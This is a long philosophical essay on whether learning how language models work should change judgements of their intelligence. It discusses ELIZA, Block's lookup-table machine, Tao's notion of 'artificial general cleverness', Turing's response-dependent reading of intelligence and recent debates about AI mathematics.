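# How learning the way language models work changes judgements of their intelligence

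## What happens when a clever program is explained

Demystification means learning how a system produces behaviour that had seemed inexplicable. It often seems to lower people's opinion of computer programs, so that what looked like intelligence starts to look like a trick. This pattern matters more now because language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, give answers that impress many people who cannot imagine how a machine could produce them. Psychology can investigate whether explanation changes what people think of these systems, but whether it should is a philosophical question.

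The classic description comes from Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, whose paper *ELIZA* (1966) presented a program that conversed in typed English. Its best-known set of rules, the DOCTOR script, made it respond roughly as a Rogerian psychotherapist would, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. In the conversation Weizenbaum printed, the user types that her boyfriend says she is depressed much of the time, and the program replies, "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED". When she types "It's true. I am unhappy", it replies, "DO YOU THINK COMING HERE WILL HELP YOU NOT TO BE UNHAPPY".

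Both replies come from a single rule. Weizenbaum, in *ELIZA*, included the whole DOCTOR script as an appendix, so a reader can follow the second reply step by step:

1. The program scans the input from left to right. It reaches a full stop before it has found any keyword, so it discards "It's true".
2. It swaps first-person words for second-person ones as it goes. "I am unhappy" becomes "you are unhappy".
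3. "I" is a keyword, and the script lists several templates under it. The program tries them in order. The first needs "want" or "need" after "you" and fails. The second is `(0 YOU ARE 0 (*SAD UNHAPPY DEPRESSED SICK) 0)`, where 0 stands for any number of words, including none, and the starred list for any one of its members. This one fits, and it cuts the sentence into six numbered parts, of which the fifth is "unhappy".
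4. The template has four stock replies, each with a gap for part five. The program used the first of them for "depressed", so it moves on to the second. After the fourth it would go back to the beginning.

The conversation ends with what looks like insight. The user types the word "Bullies", and the program asks whether this has to do with her boyfriend making her come here. "Bullies" is not a keyword. When the program finds no keyword, it can use a sentence that it stored earlier, when the user typed a phrase containing "my", and it did so here. The largest dictionary that Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords.

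Rules of this kind are enough to produce the dialogue. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe running the original code in December 2024 on an emulated computer of the period, using a printout found in MIT's archives in 2021. The program reproduced the 1966 conversation almost exactly. The printout held an early version that could not expand contractions, so the team had to type "I am depressed". When they typed "I'm depressed", the program printed a line of garbled characters.

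Weizenbaum expected readers to be less impressed by ELIZA once they understood how it worked. When someone explains a program's workings plainly enough, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away; it stands revealed as a mere collection of procedures". The observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf for intelligent things to the shelf for curios. The paper's stated aim was to change readers' minds about ELIZA in this way.

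*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) reprints a passage from a 1962 magazine article in which Weizenbaum had already made this point, more sourly. He credited Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, with the idea that people tend to find an activity intelligent until they see how it produces its results, and then feel slightly fooled and call it "merely mechanical". Weizenbaum concluded that the author of an "artificially intelligent" program is out to fool people, and he proposed measuring success by the percentage of observers fooled multiplied by the time they take to catch on.

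At least one reader reacted as Weizenbaum predicted. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the engineering firm BBN, read the paper and thought he could probably write something like that. He then wrote his own version in another programming language. Lane and colleagues recount that this copy spread across the early internet and displaced the original. Cosell also thought the program was "way cool", so even if the paper made ELIZA seem less intelligent to him, he still liked it.

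### The secretary who knew

*Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967), published a year later, describes a case that points the other way. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew that she was talking to a machine. One day she asked to try it, and after typing a few sentences she asked him, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (Berry and Ciston, 2024) quotes at length from his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, in which he wrote that he was startled by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with the program. He had come to think that short exposure to it could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

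So Weizenbaum's accounts of the same program suggest both that explanation changes judgement and that it does not. Neither account describes an experiment. His claim that the magic crumbles is a generalisation about "the observer", and he gives no count of observers. The secretary is one person in an anecdote. Berry and Ciston discuss whether Weizenbaum made her up or merged several users into one, though in an August 2024 update they say they now believe they know her name.

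The reports also concern different kinds of knowledge and different reactions. The reader of the 1966 paper learns the rules, down to the numbered gap in the stock reply. The secretary knew that ELIZA was a program, but Weizenbaum does not say that she had studied the script. A person can also ask for privacy with a program and still consider it a curio.

Weizenbaum offered a reason why people might still feel understood by a program after learning how it works. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for saying it, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. People make such assumptions in every conversation, and Shrager stresses that this is a normal part of understanding anyone, not a lapse. On this account, users feel understood largely because of their own habits of interpretation, which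 learning about the machine need not change.

Weizenbaum suggested testing this by telling people in advance that they would be talking to a machine, then finding out what the conversation led them to believe about the machine. According to Shrager, he never ran the test.

### How a language model produces an answer

Explaining a current language model takes longer than explaining ELIZA. The model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters such as punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. Separate software picks a token, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Writing a paragraph takes a hundred or more rounds.

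The probabilities depend on the network's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. The models discussed in *Talking About Large Language Models*, by the computer scientist Murray Shanahan (2022), already had hundreds of billions of them. In the first stage of training, the network receives enormous amounts of text written by people and predicts each token from the ones before it. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a *p* of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7 and a *p* of 0.01 gives about 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the total penalty, and repeats this a very large number of times. In Shanahan's example, the network comes to continue "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", without anyone writing a rule about the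 Moon landing.

A network with only this training continues documents but does not hold conversations, and Shanahan insists on distinguishing the bare model from the system around it. He describes an early way to build a conversational system from such a model. The software put a hidden passage before the user's question, written like a play script in which a person questions a knowledgeable AI, so that the most likely continuation was an answer. Developers now usually train the model on example conversations as well.

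Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning. The model produces many attempts at a task, and people, another model or an automatic check score them. For a programming task, the check can be a set of tests that the code must pass. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Shanahan held that training on human feedback leaves his basic description intact, and in one sense it does, since the model still produces one token at a time. But the probabilities now reflect both what people tend to write and what has scored well. Saying that a current model "just predicts the next word" describes the output step but omits a good part of the training.

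Models with this training typically write out a long stretch of working before they answer. This helps because each new token depends on the text so far, so later steps can use intermediate results the model has written down. The model can also write a request to run code or search the web. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. With a proof checker, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, the model can keep trying new versions until one passes.

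In late 2026, the strongest language models, working alone or in large teams, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved famous open problems in mathematics.

Weizenbaum could point to the line of the script that produced each of ELIZA's replies. The account of language models just given describes how the network is built and run, but not how its parameters produce a particular answer. Researchers disagree about how much of that anyone has worked out yet.

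### Five judgements

"Thinking less of" a program can mean several things, and writers on the subject often run them together.

- Awe is astonishment at what a system does. Psychologists have used rating scales to measure a close relative, perceived magic, which is the impression that a system does something that no known mechanism could do.
- Willingness to use a system, or to have it do a task, also goes by the name of AI receptivity.
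- Rated ability is a person's estimate of how well the system performs.
- Mind attribution means crediting the system with mental capacities such as intending, remembering or feeling.
- The verdict "intelligent" puts the system in a category, as on Weizenbaum's shelves.

A driver may use a satellite navigation device every day and think it finds routes better than she does, yet feel no awe at it, attribute no thoughts or feelings to it, and be unsure whether to call it intelligent. If a friend explains the algorithm that finds the shortest route, she might decide whether the device is intelligent, while her use of it and her other attitudes towards it stay the same.

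Awe depends heavily on what the observer already knows. In KQED's *Chatbots Don't Fool Us, We Fool Ourselves (With Joshua Jay)*, the host Jess Love quotes the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke to the magician Joshua Jay: "Any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic". Jay says that his first conversation with a chatbot left him "truly astonished", although he knew it was a machine. He also says that magicians seldom feel awe at magic because they know the methods. Yet while performing, he often thinks that the audience is missing the best part, and that the method would impress them more than the effect does. If he is right, an explanation can replace astonishment with admiration. Love admits to feeling a little "heard" by a system she knows is a machine, much like the secretary half a century earlier.

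Weizenbaum knew every rule in ELIZA and had written a paper to strip it of its magic, yet he still described programs as understanding. His 1967 article goes on to describe a more capable version, which could work out the area of a ball and ask for the facts it lacked. At the end, he wrote that the programs in the article "understood what they were being told". He meant understanding relative to a purpose, which he thought was also the only kind people have of one another.

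A survey that finds people feel less awe after a program is explained does not show that they rate its ability lower, let alone that they have changed what they would call intelligent, because each of these changes needs separate evidence.

### Three views of what explanation should do

The main philosophical dispute is whether a program should still be called intelligent once its workings have been explained. On one view, the explanation shows that the program is clever but not intelligent. The mathematician Terence Tao, who compares the effect to learning how a magic trick works, calls what current systems have "artificial general cleverness". On another view, explaining the mechanism behind intelligence does not make it any less intelligent. The Copernican view is that human intelligence is one kind among several and should lose its central place, as the Earth did after Copernicus.

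People disagree about whether the word "intelligent" applies to a system because of what it can do or because of how it does it. They also disagree about whether observers' reactions are part of the concept. "Amusing" is response-dependent in this way, since a joke that amuses nobody is hardly amusing, and if "intelligent" is similar, a loss of wonder might count directly against a machine. Another disagreement is over whether describing how engineers train a model explains its answers at all. People also disagree about whether human thought is the right standard, which affects how they read the history of chess. Many people stopped counting chess as a sign of intelligence once machines played it well. Someone who thinks those people corrected a mistake will want different tests of a language model, and different wording for the results, from someone who thinks they unfairly raised the standard.

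## The view that explanation shows cleverness, not intelligence

The mathematician Terence Tao put this view into four paragraphs on the social network Mathstodon in December 2025. He doubted that genuine general intelligence was within reach of the AI tools of the time. He thought something weaker was becoming real, which he called "artificial general cleverness" and defined as the ability to solve "broad classes of complex problems via somewhat ad hoc means". He gave four marks of such means, and a method need not have all of them:

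- They may be stochastic, which means that chance plays a part, or rely on brute force, which means trying a very large number of possibilities.
- They may be ungrounded, with nothing to tie the words to the things they are about.
- They may be fallible.
- They may be uninterpretable, so that nobody can tell how the answer came about, or else traceable to similar tricks in the training data.

Tao concluded that results obtained in this way do not come from true "intelligence". But he wrote that the tools can succeed at a growing range of tasks, especially when strict checking filters out bad attempts, and at a scale no individual could match.

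This reminded him of a magic trick. Awe at a clever trick can fade, or turn into "technical respect", once one learns how the magician did it, and he found AI tools impressive and disappointing in a similar way. The comparison is limited because explaining a mind-reading trick shows that no mind reading took place, while explaining how a model proved a theorem leaves the theorem proved. At most, the thinking that seemed to lie behind the proof was an illusion.

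People can also lose their awe of a technology by getting used to it. In a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Tao recalled that Google's search results were amazing at first and that people took them for granted within a few years. He thought the same was happening with AI, even though a system from 2026 would have stunned people in 2021. Someone who uses a chatbot for a year while reading about how it works may end up less impressed because of the reading or because the chatbot has become familiar.

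Tao's post also suggests why people might overrate a clever machine. Cleverness and intelligence are somewhat correlated in people, so someone who solves hard problems is probably intelligent in other ways too. The two are much less correlated in AI tools, because developers often optimise them for cleverness. An observer who expects the human pattern will therefore overestimate a model's intelligence, and learning how the model works would correct the mistake.

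### The argument in steps

Tao was writing a social media post and did not lay out a formal argument, but the core of it goes like this:

1. Behaviour that comes from ad hoc means of this kind is not the work of intelligence.
2. Language models produce their impressive behaviour by such means.
3. So their impressive behaviour is not the work of intelligence.

Learning how a model works can only provide evidence for step 2. Someone who rejects step 1 could know everything about the model and still call it intelligent.

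Some of the four marks are weak grounds for step 1. Fallibility is weak because everyone is fallible. Chance is weak because the software around a model can always pick the most likely token, and nobody thinks that removing the randomness would make the model intelligent. The last mark applies to almost every method, except one that people both understand and have never seen before. A method that nobody understands is uninterpretable, and one that somebody does understand may well resemble something in the training data.

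Tao explained the difference better when Patel asked him for an example of intelligence that is not just cleverness. He described two mathematicians working on a problem that neither can solve. One has an idea, they test it, it fails, they modify it, and over time they map out what works and what does not. He compared AI tools to robots in a mountain range that can jump higher than any person but cannot reach a handhold, stay there, pull others up and jump again from there. He added that when a new session starts, the model does not retain what it did in the last one.

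Tao's evidence came from the Erdős problems, a collection of more than a thousand questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. AI tools had helped to solve about fifty of them. But he said that when people ran the tools systematically over the whole collection, the success rate on any given problem was perhaps 1% or 2%, and that the public mostly heard about the successes. On this version of the view, a system that keeps trying until something works is clever, but it would have to build on partial progress to be intelligent.

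### A machine that looks up its answers

Step 1 depends on the assumption that how a system produces its behaviour can count against its intelligence, however good the behaviour is. The philosopher Ned Block defended this assumption with an imaginary machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was arguing against a definition of intelligence inspired by the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Under that definition, a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone types.

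Block imagined a large team of programmers who write down every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one of the two parties always responds sensibly. To keep the answers consistent, they might choose the ones that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. A machine stores the whole list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on until the hour is up.

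This machine would answer every question sensibly, but Block held that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of the pun in advance.

A language model could not be a table like this, because the table would be far too large. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the table covers every sequence of 100 tokens, which is about a paragraph. Each position can hold any of the 50,000 tokens, so the number of entries is

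50,000^100 = (5 × 10^4)^100 ≈ 10^470.

A model with a trillion parameters would run out of room for a lookup table of every possible token sequence at the third token, even if each parameter could hold a whole entry. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^3 three-token sequences, which is more than 10^14, and the model has only 10^12 parameters.

Most of those sequences are gibberish, so a table of only sensible text would be smaller. Block assumed that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word English sentences, a figure he called arbitrary. That allows 10^75 sequences of five sentences, which is still far too many to store. Block himself estimated 10^1500 for an hour's conversation of a hundred sentences.

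The machine's size did not trouble Block, because he was attacking a definition. If intelligence simply *is* the capacity to respond sensibly, then any machine with that capacity must be intelligent, even an impossible one, so a coherent description of an unintelligent machine that has it is enough to refute the definition. Hanoch Ben-Yami objects in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows it to be unintelligent. But many people do seem to judge the machine differently when they hear about the list, and if that change is reasonable, then whether a machine is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its responses.

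It is less clear that Block's argument counts against language models. He did not think a system has to work as people do to be intelligent. He wrote that it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that Martians were intelligent just because their mental processes turned out to be quite different from ours. He claimed only that some ways of producing sensible behaviour rule out intelligence, and he had in mind repeating what someone else had worked out. He compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who looks like a genius only to people who don't know his method.

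Block also considered the objection that his argument would apply to any machine people build. He replied that if people ever made an intelligent machine, they would probably do so by giving it mechanisms for learning and solving problems, and its intelligence would then be its own. Language models do learn, in that training adjusts their parameters until they can handle text that nobody wrote in advance. So Block's paper supports Tao only as far as models repeat other people's solutions. When a model proves something with a technique from an old paper, whoever wrote the paper deserves credit for the technique, but somebody or something still had to notice that it applied.

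A defender of Tao's view could also cite Block, who suggested combining a fairly small table with a bag of tricks like those in Weizenbaum's ELIZA. He thought engineers might find many more tricks to save memory "without making the machine any smarter". Perhaps a language model is an enormous version of that hybrid. But the tricks would have to replace something like 10^75 entries with 10^12 numbers and still give sensible answers to new questions, and Block himself thought tricks could only delay the explosion in size. Whatever makes this possible in a language model may be more than a trick, though one would have to look inside the model to find out.

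The two writers also mean different things by "intelligence". Block used it to mean having thought or reason at all. Tao, at least in the interview, used it for a way of working in which each attempt improves on the last. A system could therefore be intelligent in Block's sense without working the way Tao described.

### Reminders of what a model does

Many people accept step 2 because of the description of a language model as something that computes which words are likely to come next. In 2022 Shanahan advised users and developers to keep reminding themselves of this description. In one of his examples, Alice asks which country is south of Rwanda, and both her friend Bob and a simple chatbot answer "Burundi". Bob knows that Alice is asking, has some idea of what she wants to find out, and can look it up if she doubts him. The bare model inside the chatbot computes which words are likely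 to follow the question. Shanahan argued that knowing "Burundi" is a likely next word is different from knowing where Burundi is. "Little" is also a likely next word after "Twinkle, twinkle", where there is no such fact to know.

People have often read this as an argument that a model is *just* a next-token predictor and therefore cannot believe or understand anything. Shanahan (2024) rejected that reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*. He had meant to urge caution about words, and he regretted a sentence that seemed to rule out calling models "intelligent". In the original paper, he had credited models with "a different sort of intelligence" from that of any individual person, because they draw on text by an enormous number of people, and had denied that they cut and paste fragments of their training data.

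In the later paper, Shanahan is reluctant to use the word "belief" in its full sense for a chatbot that only exchanges text, since it cannot go and look whether a particular pot has water in it. He sees less need for caution when a system can take in images, fetch web pages or run code, as many systems in use in late 2026 can, and less still when it controls a robot. Even so, in *What kind of intelligence is an LLM*, an episode of the podcast Complexity, he called a language model an "exotic mind-like entity". When one of the hosts, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, asked how being mind-like differs from having a mind, he admitted that he was partly hedging his bets.

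Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, defend a position much closer to the one Shanahan disowned. They describe a model's answer as a random walk through a network of tokens and argue that nothing in this process separates a true continuation from a false one. In their view, a larger model estimates the probabilities better but still forms no beliefs. They list seven ways human judgement differs, including perception, lived experience, motivation and the ability to monitor one's own confidence.

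The picture of a random walk is accurate, but it applies to too many things to settle whether language models are intelligent. It also describes Block's table and, with some idealisation, a person typing, since an observer could assign probabilities to the person's next word. It doesn't explain how the model gets from the input to the probabilities. The point about truth applies better to a model that has only learned to continue text than to one whose developers have also rewarded correct proofs and working code. Even a long list of differences from people does not show a lack of intelligence if Block was right about the Martians.

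### Excellent at one problem, poor at the next

In her essay *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), Mitchell starts from what models get wrong. The title comes from a term for AI systems' uneven abilities. A system may do very well on some problems but fail on others that look similar or easier to a person.

One of her examples is a school problem that researchers at Apple altered by adding an irrelevant remark. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, regardless of the kiwis' size. Someone who half-recognises the type of problem might subtract the five and answer 185. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems with such remarks than on the originals.

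If a child solved the original problem but failed the version with the small kiwis, a teacher would suspect that the child had learned a procedure without understanding it. Mitchell reasons similarly about models, writing that one kind of skill can often predict similar skills in people but does not in AI. She also cites a network that classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately, partly by detecting rulers, because doctors had often photographed malignant lesions next to one. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended and much worse on later ones, which suggests that it had seen the earlier problems. Some of a model's answers may come from something like lookup, even though no model can be a lookup table as a whole.

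This is better evidence for step 2 than a description of token prediction, because it can distinguish between models. If a model made no such mistakes, there would be no reason to suspect it of using shallow methods, even though it still produced one token at a time. But particular mistakes go out of date quickly, and the kiwi tests used models much weaker than those of late 2026. Mitchell's broader claim, that puzzling failures have persisted as the systems have progressed, dates from June. Her conclusion is more modest than Tao's. She thinks that if models have an internal picture of the world, it is unlike ours, and she is willing to speak of their intelligence as long as nobody mistakes it for human intelligence.

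### People guess and copy too

The obvious objection to step 1 is that people also guess, memorise and reuse tricks, so if ad hoc means rule out intelligence, they also rule it out for much human work. Tao himself gave Patel some evidence for this. He said that one of the first things mathematicians do with a new problem is try the standard methods one by one, and that sometimes one works and the result is still worth publishing. Even in papers for the top journals, existing methods can usually handle about 80% of the problem. He also remembered a study that estimated how often scientists read the papers they cite by tracking how typing errors in references spread from one paper to the next.

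Block faced a more extreme form of this objection, that people might turn out to work like his machine. He was not sure what he would say then, but thought he might have to admit that the machine was intelligent. The possibility did not worry him, because he was confident that people do not work that way. Tao's view relies on a similar belief, that most of what people do when they think well is more than a collection of tricks. That belief is about psychology, and it could be less true than it seems.

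The usual reply is that people transfer what they learn more reliably than models do. Someone who has worked on a problem for a month knows more about related problems afterwards, even if they failed to solve it. Mitchell supports her case by quoting Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in late 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". According to this reply, people use tricks but also have an understanding that lets them judge when a trick applies and what to do when it fails.

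In mathematics the reply is much weaker than it was at the start of 2026. In March, Tao expected the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. He could imagine people solving such a problem with extremely powerful AI tools, but did not think leaving an AI to solve it in one go was the right approach. In September he and 24 other Fields Medal winners signed a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, stating that models could now solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17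 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers.

One can no longer explain the record of AI tools by saying that they solve only the problems that happen to suit them. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as pointing out that people had for decades named this problem as the warning sign to watch for. The image of robots that can only jump and fall back is also hard to apply to such a long proof, whose later steps depend on a great many earlier ones.

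Still, the proof is compatible with Tao's definition of cleverness. He had predicted success at scale where strict checking could filter out failures, and Lean's checking is about as strict as possible. A finished proof does not show whether the models learned from each failed idea or made an enormous number of attempts. People also don't yet understand the ideas in it. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, complain that proofs like this give people no insight, and Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects that mathematicians will probably need years to extract and reconstruct the ideas. If they find a new kind of mathematics in those 17 million lines, it will be hard to keep calling the method ad hoc, whereas mostly known techniques and exhaustive case-checking would support Tao's description.

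The reply about transfer is stronger for tasks that nobody can check automatically, and for learning from experience. In March Tao could say that a model kept nothing from one session to the next. Software can save a model's notes and supply them again later, but this is more limited than a mathematician's memory. Even here, though, people and models differ in degree. The models that solved Erdős problems often did so by combining an obscure technique with a result from elsewhere in the literature, which is a kind of transfer, even if people do it more reliably. Tao's post was also about "current tools", which have changed a lot in the year since he wrote it.

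## The view that explaining a mechanism does not remove intelligence

Alan Turing described the effect of explanation well before Weizenbaum did. His 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery", unpublished in his lifetime according to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, ends with a section called "Intelligence as an emotional concept". There he wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. He argued that people who can explain and predict its behaviour are little tempted to see intelligence in it. So one observer might call an object intelligent while another, who had found out its rules, would not.

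Turing did not say which of the two observers would be right. Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, argues that "emotional concept" was his term for what philosophers now call a response-dependent concept, and compares intelligence to colour and beauty. On response-dependent theories of colour, a tomato is red only if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions, so a list of the wavelengths it reflects does not fully describe its colour. On Proudfoot's reading, something is likewise intelligent only if it appears intelligent. Turing also made the judgement depend partly on the object's own properties, so Proudfoot does not conclude that any judgement is as good as another.

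This reading explains why Turing's test, the imitation game, measures the judge's reaction. In the 1948 version, the judge plays chess against either a person or a "paper machine", someone who works out each move by following written rules with pencil and paper. The judge has to say which it is. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) extended the game to typed conversation on almost any subject. A machine does well if judges misidentify it as often as they misidentify a man pretending to be a woman.

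The players are out of sight, so a machine loses nothing by looking like a machine. The judge also can't see how the machine works. The game therefore keeps out exactly the knowledge that, according to the 1948 report, makes people stop seeing intelligence. In a 1952 radio discussion, Turing added that the judges should not be experts on machines. On the response-dependent reading, his criterion comes to this:

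*A computer is intelligent if, in an unrestricted imitation game in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average judge.*

The words "in the actual world" exclude Block's impossibly large table of conversations.

In the 1948 passage, Turing may simply have been describing a bias, since "temptation" is a word people use for mistakes. But if the impression of intelligence were a mistake, it would be strange to design a test that a machine passes by creating that impression. The choice of reading matters because if Turing meant a bias, an explanation changes only people's opinions of the machine, whereas on the response-dependent reading it might change whether the machine is intelligent.

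### If someone fully understood the brain

That consequence is hard to accept once one applies it to people:

1. Something is intelligent only if it appears intelligent to whoever is judging it.
2. Nothing appears intelligent to a judge who knows all the rules it follows.
3. Some judge could, in principle, know all the rules that a human brain follows.
4. So if that judge's verdict counts, no human being is intelligent.

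Turing saw that step 2 might apply to brains. In the 1952 discussion, which Proudfoot quotes, he said that once we can see cause and effect at work in a brain, we regard it as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work" rather than thinking. But step 2 is not obviously true. A being that could follow every neuron in Alice's head could also know that she took an umbrella because she had heard the forecast, and the account of her neurons would give it no reason to reject that explanation.

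If step 2 is true, though, one could say that Alice is intelligent for her friends but not for the all-knowing being. But then people who seem to disagree about a language model would not contradict each other, since each would be reporting how the model seems to them.

A response-dependence theorist would more likely say that only normal observers count, and that the all-knowing being is not one. This works well for colour, because a physicist who studies optics still sees tomatoes as red. It works less well for intelligence, because it would disqualify observers for knowing too much, and in most matters extra knowledge makes someone a better judge. The average observer also changes over time. If the public learned more about language models and became harder to impress, a model could stop being intelligent without changing. Basing the standard on the public of a particular year would prevent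 this, but someone would have to choose the year.

Another option is to fix the conditions instead of the observers, so that everyone has to judge from typed answers alone. The all-knowing being would presumably then find people intelligent. An expert could still use her knowledge of language models to think of harder questions, such as an arithmetic problem with an irrelevant remark about small kiwis, but she could not mark down a good answer because of how the machine produced it. The drawback is that anything she might learn by looking inside the machine becomes irrelevant, even if she finds a lookup table.

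A final reply is to treat success in the game as sufficient but not necessary for intelligence. Turing allowed in 1950 that a machine might think and still fail. Alice could then fail to impress the all-knowing being and still be intelligent. But this reply gives up Proudfoot's claim that an intelligent thing *must* appear intelligent, along with much of the comparison with colour.

All the ways of defending human intelligence also apply to machines, except the first, which makes every judgement of intelligence depend on who is judging. If the all-knowing being's lack of awe does not count against Alice's intelligence, a programmer's lack of awe does not by itself count against a language model's. So even if intelligence is response-dependent, ceasing to be amazed by a model does not show that it is unintelligent.

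### The case in *Nature*

A more recent defence, by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), rests on what a system can do rather than on observers' reactions. In their *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, they answered yes. They started from a common informal definition, on which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. They made this more precise by requiring breadth, meaning ability in areas as different as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. They drew no exact line but used clear cases to show how much is enough: people have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it, however well it calculates.

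Johnson reports for the University of California that they also said general intelligence need not be perfect, cover every subject, work like a human mind or exceed human ability. No individual person is perfect or covers every subject.

The evidence comes in three tiers. The lowest covers basic literacy and ordinary conversation, and judges in one Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The expert tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues thought that the best models had reached the first two tiers and that general intelligence does not require the third. Nine months later, Alpöge and Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Williams reported. The proof suggests that the top tier is no longer out of reach, at least in mathematics.

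They treat this evidence like evidence about people. In a passage quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, they point out that before crediting other people with understanding, nobody tries to "peer inside their heads". People usually infer understanding from what others say and do. Philosophers call this an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for the evidence if it were true. When a new colleague solves problems in several fields and explains her solutions, her intelligence explains this better than luck or a hidden earpiece would.

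Several of the objections that Chen and colleagues answer are about mechanism. One is that models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on truly new problems. This can be tested, and models have since solved problems that nobody had solved before. A critic can reply that models solved them by interpolating between known cases, not by extrapolating. One commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, thinks there are strong theoretical reasons to believe that models only interpolate, but adds that most of what people do, even in science, is interpolation too.

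Another commenter there points out that interpolation and extrapolation are hard to distinguish when the data have many features. Suppose a new case lies "between" known ones if there is a known case for every combination of higher and lower values around it. With two features this takes 2² = 4 known cases, and with 50 it takes 2^50, which is more than 10^15. Language has far more than 50 features, so nearly every new sentence is an extrapolation by this standard, although almost nothing is under looser ones. The claim that a model only interpolates is therefore not very informative until someone specifies which problems such a model would fail to solve.

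A related objection is that models lack a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they work. Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed. A system that can say what would happen if someone tipped a full glass has this ability with respect to glasses. Ali Hasan, a commenter on Daily Nous, notes that this brief reply does not address the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but gives sensible written answers to questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for manipulating the characters. The man could also answer questions about tipped glasses, so anyone who thinks that nothing in the room understands Chinese will want more from a world model than correct predictions.

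Critics also point out that children learn language from far less text than models do. Chen and colleagues answer that someone who takes ten years to become a chess master plays as well as someone who takes one. This is right about the level of skill, but the critics' point was about how models acquire it. Elisa Freschi, commenting on Daily Nous, argues that the difference is too great to be one of speed and suggests that babies recognise patterns, whereas models need sheer quantity. Chen and colleagues can accept that children and models learn differently, because their view doesn't require intelligence to work as it does in people. The difference would be a problem for them only if it affected later performance, for example if models failed to cope with something unfamiliar.

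### Fruit, gold and stage magic

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting on Daily Nous, agrees that we infer intelligence from behaviour but thinks that Chen and colleagues leave out part of the evidence. In a grocery store, a quick look is enough to tell that something grew on a tree, but it would no longer be enough if we learned that many people had spent years making things that look like fruit. He argues that it similarly matters that engineers built language models, and that taking this into account is not a bias.

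The rule for updating a belief on new evidence makes the disagreement clearer:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if intelligent) / P(evidence if not intelligent)

As an invented example, suppose an intelligent system would hold a good conversation 90% of the time, and an unintelligent one trained on human conversation would do so 80% of the time. The ratio is about 1.1, so a good conversation should barely change anyone's mind. Now suppose an intelligent system would solve 20% of a set of new research problems and an unintelligent one 1%. The ratio is 20, so seeing a system solve one of these problems should move someone from odds of one to four in favour of intelligence to odds of five to one.

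Maudlin's point is that training on human text raises the chance that an unintelligent system would sound intelligent, so learning about the training should make people less impressed by how a model sounds. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* similarly complains that the AI industry "uses language to forge the evidence". But the strength of this point depends on the task, because it is easier to fake sounding like a mathematician than to fake a new proof that passes a proof checker.

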